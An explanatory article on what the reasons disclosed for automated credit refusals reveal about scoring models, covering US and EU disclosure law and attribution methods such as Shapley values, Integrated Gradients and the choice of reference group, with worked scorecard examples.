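# What the Disclosed Factors Behind an Automated Decision Reveal About a Black-Box Model

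## What it means to disclose the factors behind a decision

Factor disclosure means telling someone which information led to a decision, without sharing the model that produced it. The practice is oldest in US consumer credit, where lenders usually have to give their main reasons for rejecting an application.

Take a person who applies for a loan and receives a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that regulates consumer lending, publishes a sample letter for lenders that use a points system. In the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) the lender explains that the application did not score enough points, and then lists where the applicant did badly compared with others: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit bureau report. (An inquiry is a request to see someone's credit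 record, typically from another lender.)

The applicant learns little else about the model. The list doesn't show which occupation would have scored better, how many inquiries were too many, or how close the total score was to passing. What a reader can infer from four such phrases depends on the kind of model and on how the lender derived the list from it.

### Models, scores and black boxes

In credit scoring, a model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person, called features, into a number, called a score. Features might include income or the number of late payments. The lender approves applications whose score reaches a threshold. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found no universal threshold, because lenders choose their own based on how much risk they will bear.

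The same study contrasts scoring with decisions by loan officers, who often check an application against a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may reject it at the first one it fails. The failed hurdle is then easy to identify as the reason for the refusal. In a scoring system, strength in one area can offset weakness in another, so no single feature is "the" reason in the same sense. For example, a rejected applicant with many inquiries might have passed with an older credit history. Lenders therefore have to calculate the principal reasons for a score, and they can do so in more than one way.

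Most applicants face a black-box model, one whose path from inputs to output they cannot follow. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine-learning models. Each needs a different remedy. A bank's scoring table may fit on one page but be opaque to applicants because the bank keeps it secret. Publishing it would fix that for anyone willing to add up points, but a reader who has never heard of a revolving account would still need an adviser or a plainer text. A model with millions of interacting parameters can be opaque even to the engineers who built it, though they can inspect every parameter.

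A model is usually called a black box because it is secret, complex, or both. Disclosing the factors behind a decision reveals a little about the model and keeps the rest secret, which is part of why lenders like it. The model remains just as complex, and someone still has to check whether the short list of disclosed factors matches what the model did.

### Four questions about one decision

A person who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know any of four things, and a list of factors serves them unequally.

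A list of disclosed factors names some of the inputs the model used. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such lists by design highlight a few features and withhold the rest, since a full list could run to hundreds of entries. If the list is accurate, it shows that the model used the features on it, but very little about whether the model used any others.

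A disclosure can also show how much each input counted. The order of a list can show this roughly, and the lender can add numbers to show it precisely. US lenders do not have to give numbers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The applicant may also want to know what change would have altered the result. Answering this requires the direction and size of the change and the position of the threshold. Barocas and colleagues give an example of such a counterfactual explanation, in which an applicant is told that $5,000 more in income would have brought approval. The official commentary's methods for choosing principal reasons compare the applicant with an average, not with the threshold, so they tend to identify the worst deficiencies, whereas a counterfactual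 may identify a near miss that the applicant could soon correct.

A list of the factors behind a single decision, however accurate, cannot explain why the model learned to treat an input as it does. That depends on the records of past borrowers and the procedure that fitted the model to them. The CFPB commentary allows for this gap. If "age of automobile" was an actual reason, the lender must disclose it even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

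### A scorecard whose reasons are exact

For some models, the list can describe the reasoning exactly. The classic example is a scorecard, a table that gives points for each range of each feature. A person's score is the sum of the points that apply to them. The Federal Reserve built a scorecard from the credit records of about 200,000 people for its 2007 study. It predicts the chance that a person will avoid serious trouble, such as a payment 90 days late, on any account over 18 months. Each point represents a tenth of a percentage point of that probability.

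The study has separate cards for different kinds of credit record. The card for people with at least three accounts and no major blemish has eight features. Suppose a lender used it with a cut-off of 380 points. The cut-off and the applicant below are invented, but the points come from the Federal Reserve table, and the averages are calculated from the share of people the table gives for each range. The scores leave out any constant that everyone receives, because it cancels in the comparison.

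| Feature | Applicant | Points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since latest delinquency (late payment) | 5 | 310 | 455 | 145 |
| Balances as a share of limits, revolving accounts such as credit cards | 85% | −99 | −15 | 84 |
| Average age of accounts | 30 months | 104 | 152 | 48 |
| Non-installment accounts with a balance above half the limit | 3 | −50 | −12 | 38 |
| Credit inquiries | 9 | −36 | −12 | 24 |
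| Open personal finance loans | 1 | −23 | −4 | 19 |
| Total credit limits | $12,000 | 35 | 52 | 17 |
| Longest lateness ever | Under 60 days | 0 | −27 | −27 |
| Total | | 241 | 589 | 348 |

The applicant has 241 points, 139 short of the cut-off. One method the CFPB accepts is to pick the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. This example uses everyone on the card in place of all applicants, and the last column gives the ranking. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the letter would list a recent delinquency, high balances relative to limits, a short credit history and the number of accounts with high balances.

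The shortfalls add up to 348 points, the full difference between this applicant's score and the average. The delinquency lowers the score by 145 points relative to the average, regardless of the other seven features. Anyone with the scorecard can check the sum.

Unlike the letter, the scorecard also shows what would have changed the result. Paying every credit card balance down to a quarter of its limit would improve two features at once and add 144 points, bringing the total to 385, enough for approval. The top-ranked reason can't be fixed as quickly. If the applicant only waited, with no new accounts or late payments and the other features unchanged, the delinquency and the accounts would take fourteen months to age enough for approval. An applicant who addressed the reasons in the order listed would therefore not start with the fastest way to get approved.

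Even the full card does not show why each feature gets the points it does. Two of its features record lateness. People with no value for either, presumably because they have never paid late, get 485 points for one and lose 24 for the other, for a total of 461. People whose only lapse was brief and at least 44 months ago get 474 and lose nothing. So never having paid late scores 13 points lower than one brief, old lapse. The Federal Reserve notes that credit features overlap and that weights fitted jointly differ from those each feature would get alone. That is probably the cause here, though confirming it would require the data.

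The lender also has some discretion over the list. Lenders commonly translate features into standard phrases, or reason codes; the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of 23. If the lender put both lateness features under one phrase and both balance features under another, high balances would come first, with a shortfall of 122 points, and lateness second, with 118. This grouping would reverse the order even though the model and the applicant are the same, and both lists would accurately reflect the scorecard.

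The arithmetic works mainly because the score is additive, meaning that it is a sum to which each feature contributes separately. The weights are also known, and it helps that there are few features. Four reasons cover 315 of the 348 points here, and a typical credit-scoring model has only eight to fifteen features, according to industry sources cited by the Federal Reserve. Even in this model, the score is additive only within a card. One account with a collection agency would move the applicant to a different card, on which a delinquency five months old earns 124 more points than a current one, instead of 310 more.

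Machine-learning models usually lack these properties. They may use hundreds of features, and the effect of one feature often depends on the values of others. For example, if a model deducts 100 points only when an applicant has both a recent delinquency and high balances, removing either problem restores all 100 points, so each appears to be responsible for the whole loss. Dividing the loss between them requires a convention that the model itself does not determine. One such convention is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which features can be added. Some developers avoid this difficulty by building models that keep the additive form.

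### Faithfulness, and who receives the list

When a separate procedure computes the reasons for a decision, those reasons can be wrong about the model. Their accuracy is usually called faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Because faithfulness concerns only how well the explanation matches the model, a list of reasons can be perfectly faithful to a model that makes poor or unlawful decisions.

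Shanklin and colleagues argue that this definition is incomplete without specifying what the explanation means. A list of four reasons could mean that the refusal depended on those four features, or that those four were enough to produce it. Both readings hold for the scorecard applicant. Replacing the scores on the four listed features with average points raises the total to 556, an easy pass. Keeping those four scores and using average points for everything else gives a total of 274, still a refusal. When the score is a plain sum, the two tests always favour the same features among lists of equal length, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that, in general, such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A lender's assurance that its reasons are "faithful" therefore means little unless the lender also names the test.

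Faithfulness matters to everyone who receives a list, but the affected person and the auditor need it for different purposes. The affected person has to work out whether one decision rests on correct data, whether to dispute it and what to do before applying again. Errors in the data are often mundane. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) mentions outdated job details, duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone with the same name. If the scorecard applicant had never paid late and the delinquency were a namesake's, the corrected total would be 392 points and the loan would be approved. The words "recent delinquency" would probably alert the applicant to that error. A wrong figure for the average age of accounts might go unnoticed, since few people know theirs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*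 (2026) describes a home buyer whose bank has a faulty record of her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation may or may not expose the mistake, and the paper recommends the simpler course of asking her to confirm the record. To do that, she needs to see the values the lender used, which a list of factor names leaves out.

An auditor, whether a regulator, a court expert or a bank's own validation team, has to judge the whole system. Auditors typically check whether the model works equally well for different groups, and whether any feature acts as a proxy, carrying information about race or sex that the model was never given. The list of factors disclosed to one applicant provides only a single observation for these checks. The Federal Reserve assembled 301,536 credit records and matched them to demographic data, including race, sex and age. Its *Findings on Differential Effect* tested whether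 each feature's weight would change if the model were estimated in a demographically neutral setting. The researchers had to refit the model to do this, which would have been impossible using refusal letters alone, however many they had.

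## What the law requires to be disclosed

Lenders send refusal letters like the scorecard applicant's because US law requires them to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and several other grounds, along with a duty to give reasons. European law regulates these decisions through data protection, so it covers phone contracts and job applications as well as loans. It requires decision-makers to explain how they used a person's data, rather than list reasons as US law does.

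### Principal reasons in US credit

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, covers lenders that refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the application fell short of the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's sample letter opens by reporting a low score, so it would break the rules if it stopped there.

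Congress had two main aims, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement that draws on court rulings and a Senate report. Lenders who know they must explain themselves have less room to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit record or correct a mistake. Neither aim works if the reasons are inaccurate. The official comments on the regulation, which the CFPB maintains, set out what accuracy involves and how much detail a lender owes:

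- Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- Comment 9(b)(2)-3 frees the lender from describing how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- Comment 9(b)(2)-4 deals with scoring systems. The lender may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- Comment 9(b)(2)-5 leaves the method of picking reasons open. It names two acceptable comparisons with other applicants' scores and allows any other method with "substantially similar" results.

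A lender can comply with these comments by disclosing only some of the inputs the model used.

The comments also don't define "principal". They set no fixed number of reasons, though they advise giving no more than four. Four reasons were enough to cover most of the scorecard applicant's shortfall. But if a model bases a refusal on thirty features of similar weight, the lender must either call a few of them principal or send a longer list, which the CFPB considers unhelpful. The comments don't specify which the lender should do.

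Some refusals do not come from a model, and the notice need not make that obvious. Where a lender combines a score with a loan officer's judgement, comment 9(b)(2)-7 requires reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If an application passes the scoring stage and an officer then rejects it, the reasons must describe what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same facts. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also refuse automatically on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then name that fact. Any of these processes could produce a letter that lists "recent delinquency", so a reader has to know which one the lender used before treating the letter as evidence about the model.

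### Key factors behind a credit score

The same letter may include a second list, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This law governs consumer reports, the files that credit bureaus and similar companies sell about people. Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who acts against a person because of such a report must notify that person. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it.

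The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statutory definition of key factors as the relevant elements or reasons that hurt the individual's score, "listed in the order of their importance". The list is generally limited to four factors, with a fifth allowed if the number of credit inquiries is a key factor. The required order shows the reader roughly how much each input counted, information that the comments on Regulation B do not require.

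However, key factors explain only the score, and the lender's decision may also rest on other things. For example, a lender might combine a bureau score with income and loan size. The key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history, even though the lender refused the loan because of income. An applicant who read only the key factors would pay down the cards and be refused again. Under comment 9(b)(2)-9, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA duty, and neither does saying that the lender obtained a credit report. If late payments in the report led to the refusal, the lender has to name them.

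ECOA binds only creditors, so outside credit a person may get only the FCRA list of key factors, or no list. For example, a landlord who rejects a tenant over an entry in a consumer report, without using a credit score, has no key factors to disclose.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

The duty to give reasons is older than machine learning in lending, and some lenders now use models that make those reasons hard to identify. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a note, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

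Many lenders work from the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said they cannot just tick the nearest item when none fits. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thinks of profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

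Under the circular's reading, a lender has to name the feature itself, however odd it looks. A looser reading would let the lender name the broad concept the feature is meant to measure, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell a model that scores profession from one that scores income.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day in all. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought explained that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement in any case. The notice contains general criticism of guidance but no argument that either circular misread the law. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

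Withdrawing the circulars changed less than it first appears, because neither had created a duty. The CFPB had described them as general statements of policy, and their central points come from texts that remain in force. The requirement to describe factors accurately is in comment 9(b)(2)-2, and the ban on ticking the closest item is in the comments to the regulation's appendix of sample forms. The withdrawal removed the worked examples and the note about validating post-hoc explanations. No federal document now advises lenders against writing "insufficient projected income" when the actual factor was the applicant's profession, although a court could still reject that wording. The CFPB has said that it will not prioritise action against companies that depart from withdrawn guidance, but state attorneys general and the banking regulators keep their own powers. NCLC also advises consumer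 lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB changed what an applicant can do with a listed factor but kept the duty to list it. Regulation B had long recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under it, a person could challenge a neutral policy that harmed a protected group much more than others, without showing that the lender meant to discriminate. The old commentary noted that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged this way.

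The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test and states that ECOA does not authorise these claims. The agency argues mainly that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in employment and housing law. But the Senate report on the 1976 amendments said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA authorises these claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit against it is under way. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and briefing will run into January 2027.

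The final rule amends the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. It does not change the requirements for notices of refusal, and the CFPB's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among the topics covered. A lender must therefore still name "type of occupation" if occupation was a principal reason for the refusal. An applicant who suspected that this factor worked against one sex could once have used the notice as a lead for a disparate-impact claim under ECOA. On the CFPB's present reading, the applicant would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their sex, and a list of factors seldom helps to show that.

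Regulators will also receive fewer reasons for denial in bulk, because a separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped them from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide this information, whatever sector it is in. The GDPR has no equivalent of the refusal letter with its four reasons.

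This raised a problem for credit scores, because one company often calculates the score and another acts on it. A bank could say it had only received the score, and the agency could say it had not made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises the ruling, calculating the score is itself the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The agency must therefore provide the explanation. This helps the affected person because the agency knows the model and the bank may not. But the agency can explain only its score, and it may not know the bank's threshold or what else the bank considered. Key factors in the United States have the same limit.

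In February 2025, the CJEU made clearer what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

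According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Arthur Cox notes that a detailed description of every step in the process fails for the same reason.

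The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Even with the complete formula, the phone customer might not know which record to check. Publishing the formula removes only secrecy, one of Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity. An auditor might well prefer the formula, but the Court was ruling on what the affected person needs.

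The CJEU also suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation. It held that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In the scorecard example, a US notice would list the applicant's recent delinquency and high balances. An explanation along the Court's lines could add that the lender would have approved the loan if every card balance had been at a quarter of its limit. The Court only suggested this, so a controller may be able to meet the standard in another way. According to Arthur Cox, controllers may also have to hand over data they created themselves, such as the person's credit profile. A US notice of principal reasons need not include such data.

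Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its algorithm was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or someone else's protected data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that national law may not, as a general rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This conflict seldom arises under US law, because a notice that names four factors without their weights reveals little that a competitor could use.

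### EU rules for consumer credit and high-risk AI

The GDPR right centres on decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender whose staff genuinely review each score may fall outside it. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, is wider. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

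The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) treats this as the central EU provision for explaining credit scores. The consumer should learn from the "effects on the decision" whether the score determined the outcome or was one consideration among several. The provision does not explicitly require the lender to state how much each input contributed, and national courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

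The directive also limits which inputs a lender may use. Article 18(3) requires the assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. An honest explanation could therefore reveal a breach on its own, for instance by showing that a model used information unrelated to the consumer's finances. US notices are less likely to reveal a violation this way, since lenders may use a factor whose link to creditworthiness is unclear as long as they disclose it and it is not otherwise unlawful.

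Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a more general right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation must clearly explain what part the AI system played and what the decision was mainly based on. This duty does not apply to the company that built the system.

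Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to it because the Consumer Credit Directive already grants an explanation. By the same logic, Article 86 would probably not apply where the GDPR right covers a fully automated decision. It would then be most useful for decisions outside consumer credit that people make with the help of AI, such as hiring. The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone relying on the article would need to check its date in the current consolidated text.

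Górski doubts that technical explanations can satisfy any of these provisions. In one of the paper's examples, an age of 55 contributed 40% to a rejection. Knowing this tells someone about the model, but not whether the lender was entitled to refuse them. On this view, the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision. The distinction is real, but the argument is less secure as a reading of current law. Article 18(8) refers to the logic of the processing, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU asked for the procedure and principles the company had applied, not for a justification of them.

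### New rules in Colorado and California

US states are extending similar duties beyond credit. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act (SB 26-189) takes effect in January 2027. On 6 October 2026, the state's Department of Law published an interim draft of the implementing rules, which covers disclosure, data correction and the reconsideration of decisions.

There is already a dispute over how specific the disclosures must be. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, who objects to disclosures that name only categories of data. A rejected job applicant who learns that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement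 of twelve, they can check the record, question how the employer applied the requirement, or argue that the inference was wrong.

Thornhill also asks the department to separate the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on that output. This request resembles Górski's but is easier to meet, because an employer can state why it followed a score without proving that doing so was right. The proposals are Thornhill's own, and the department has not adopted them.

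Regulations under California's consumer privacy law apply from January 2027 to businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. Consumers will be able to ask these businesses about the system's logic and how it led to the outcome in their case.

### The regimes compared

| Law | Who must explain | When | What the person receives | Which questions it answers |
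|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | Lenders | After an adverse decision | Specific principal reasons | Which inputs the decision used, in part |
| FCRA (US) | Anyone who used a credit score with a consumer report | After an adverse decision | The score and its key factors, in order of importance | Which inputs lowered the score, and their rank |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | The controller, which may be a scoring agency | On request | Which personal data the controller used, and how | Which inputs and how they counted; sometimes what change would have altered the result |
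| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Lenders | On request | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the automated processing | How the processing affected the decision; detail on single inputs is unsettled |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using a high-risk system | On request | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Which considerations mattered, in broad terms |
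| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Organisations using automated decision technology | From January 2027 | Depends on the final rules | Depends on the final rules |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Businesses using automated technology for significant decisions | On request | The logic of the system and the outcome | How the system reached the outcome, in general terms |

No law in the table clearly entitles the affected person to learn why a model came to treat an input as it does.

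The US federal and EU provisions also lack a numerical test for whether an explanation is accurate enough. Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Comment 9(b)(2)-5 comes closest to a test, since it accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but it does not define how similar. Two lenders with the same model could therefore use different methods, send the same applicant different reasons and each believe that it had complied. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that US law requires faithful reasons, but that this requirement alone does not determine how to produce or test them.

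## How a model's score becomes a list of reasons

US law lets lenders decide how to pick their principal reasons, so the list in a refusal letter depends on the lender's choices as well as on the model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes those choices in detail. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, developed the framework in discussions with large banks that build their own models.

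While developing a model, a lender chooses an attribution method, which measures how much each feature contributed to a score, and a reference group to compare applicants with. It also decides which features belong under which reason code. When the lender refuses an applicant, software computes the contributions, adds up those that share a reason code, sorts the totals and keeps the top four or five. The refusal letter then gives the standard wording for each of those codes, and every step in this process loses some information about the model.

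### Why lenders gave up proxy models

In a scorecard, each feature's contribution is a difference in points, so lenders can calculate it without a special attribution method. Machine-learning models have no table of points. Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Others use neural networks, which pass the features through several layers of calculation.

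Some lenders first got around this by training a linear regression, known as a proxy model, to predict the complex model's scores, and then taking the reasons from the regression. But a plain linear regression gives a feature the same weight for everyone. Suppose the complex model lowers the score for high balances only when the applicant has also paid late recently. The regression spreads that penalty over everyone with high balances, so some letters would list high balances as a reason when they hadn't lowered the applicant's score. FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely regard proxy models as too inaccurate, and it advises against using them for notices.

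LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a separate proxy model for each applicant. It generates profiles, runs them through the complex model, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the resulting scores, giving most weight to the profiles closest to the applicant. The coefficients show how small changes to the applicant's profile would affect the score. FinRegLab notes that the results can change a lot with the number of profiles and the definition of "close". In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out a further problem specific to refusals. A notice has to explain the difference between a refused applicant and an approved one. If the two are far apart, a straight line fitted around the refused applicant may be badly wrong for the approved one.

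### Shapley values

Lenders increasingly use Shapley values, which are calculated from the complex model itself. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the players are the model's features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, adapted a simple version called baseline Shapley to credit refusals. It starts from one approved reference profile and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each switch moves the score. It then does the same for every possible order of switching. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its movements over all the orders. In symbols, the value of feature i is:

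φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score for a profile with the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches from its reference value to the applicant's, after the features in S have switched. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, each feature goes first in two of the six orders, so the change in score when it switches first gets a weight of one third.

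The values always add up to the full difference in score. In the earlier example, the score drops by 100 points only when a recent delinquency and high balances occur together. Each problem lowers the score by 0 points if it is added first and by 100 if it is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each a value of 50.

Nair and colleagues measure contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person will default, because models are often simpler on that scale. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

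Direct calculation requires scoring every combination of switched and unswitched features, which means 1,024 profiles for ten features and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider this manageable, but a model with hundreds of features requires a faster method.

### Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

For tree models, lenders often use the Interventional Tree Explainer, part of the open-source software library SHAP. It makes the same kind of comparison as baseline Shapley, but with each member of a reference group, and averages the results. Any one path through a small tree involves only a few features, so the software can quickly find exact values without trying every combination.

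The method is "interventional", meaning that it takes the features that have not switched yet from the reference applicant, even if the resulting mixture of two people is unrealistic. A conditional version instead averages over the values that are likely for someone who shares the applicant's switched features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prefer conditional values because they account for the dependence between features. But a conditional value can also credit a feature that the model never uses because it is correlated with one that the model does use. This is a serious drawback for a refusal notice, since Regulation B allows a lender to list only factors that the system scored.

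The interventional version gives unused features a value of zero, but it may score impossible combinations of features. For instance, it might combine one person's card balance and limit with another's utilisation (the balance as a share of the limit). In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) avoid this by switching the three together. Unrealistic combinations of other features can still occur, and the model's scores for them may be unreliable because its training data included few similar cases.

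Lenders with neural networks tend to use Integrated Gradients. Instead of switching features one at a time, this method moves all of them gradually along a straight line from the reference profile r to the applicant x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

At each point on the line, the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score f changes with feature i. The integral averages that rate along the line, and multiplying the average by the feature's total change gives the feature's contribution. The method needs a smooth model, so it suits neural networks but not ordinary trees, whose scores change in jumps.

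Integrated Gradients also divides the whole difference in score among the features, but it may divide it differently from Shapley values. Suppose a score equals the first feature times the square of the second, and both features go from 0 to 1, raising the score by 1. Shapley values give each feature half, because neither changes the score while the other is 0. Integrated Gradients gives one third to the first feature and two thirds to the second. Both calculations are correct, so two lenders with the same model may rank the reasons differently without either making an error.

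### How the reference group changes the ranking

An attribution explains the difference between the applicant and somebody else, so changing the comparison can change the main reason. This happens even with a model that only adds up points. In this invented example, a lender assigns risk points for three factors, refuses anyone with more than 240, and turns down half of its applicants. One refused applicant has 160 points for late payments, 120 for high card balances and 100 for a short credit history, a total of 380. Each cell shows the applicant's points minus the average for the reference group.

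| Reference group | Late payments | High card balances | Short credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 160 − 90 = 70 | 120 − 40 = 80 | 100 − 60 = 40 | High card balances |
| Approved applicants | 160 − 30 = 130 | 120 − 20 = 100 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Late payments |
| Applicants who only just passed | 160 − 120 = 40 | 120 − 70 = 50 | 100 − 40 = 60 | Short credit history |

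Approved applicants at this lender rarely have late payments, so the applicant's late payments stand out in a comparison with all of them. Those who barely passed often have late payments but made up for them with long credit histories, so the applicant's short history stands out in a comparison with that group.

According to FinRegLab, many SHAP tools compare an applicant with a random sample of the data used to build the model unless the lender specifies otherwise. Many lenders choose approved applicants as the comparison group instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal. Others use all applicants. Some measure how far each factor fell below the best possible score, so they don't have to redo the comparison whenever the cut-off changes.

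The official comments on Regulation B name two comparisons, both dating from 1982. One is with all applicants, and the other is with those at or slightly above the passing score. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, acknowledged that it may be unclear how to apply them to AI models. A lender that uses all approved applicants instead is following neither method, so its results must be "substantially similar" to those of one of them. In the table, they match neither, and the two official methods also give different main reasons.

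Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often such changes occur in simulated credit records. They trained a gradient-boosted model, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose one group at random and the other by taking the people whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. The two comparisons gave different main reasons for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed the main reason for only about 7%, so the choice of reference group mattered more than the model's errors.

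The most pronounced case found was an applicant with one seriously overdue account who was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to the log-odds and revolving credit (mainly credit cards) contributed −0.07, slightly in the applicant's favour. The applicants in the similar group all had late payments too, but used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. A letter based on the random group would therefore leave out revolving credit, the largest factor when the applicant is compared with the similar group.

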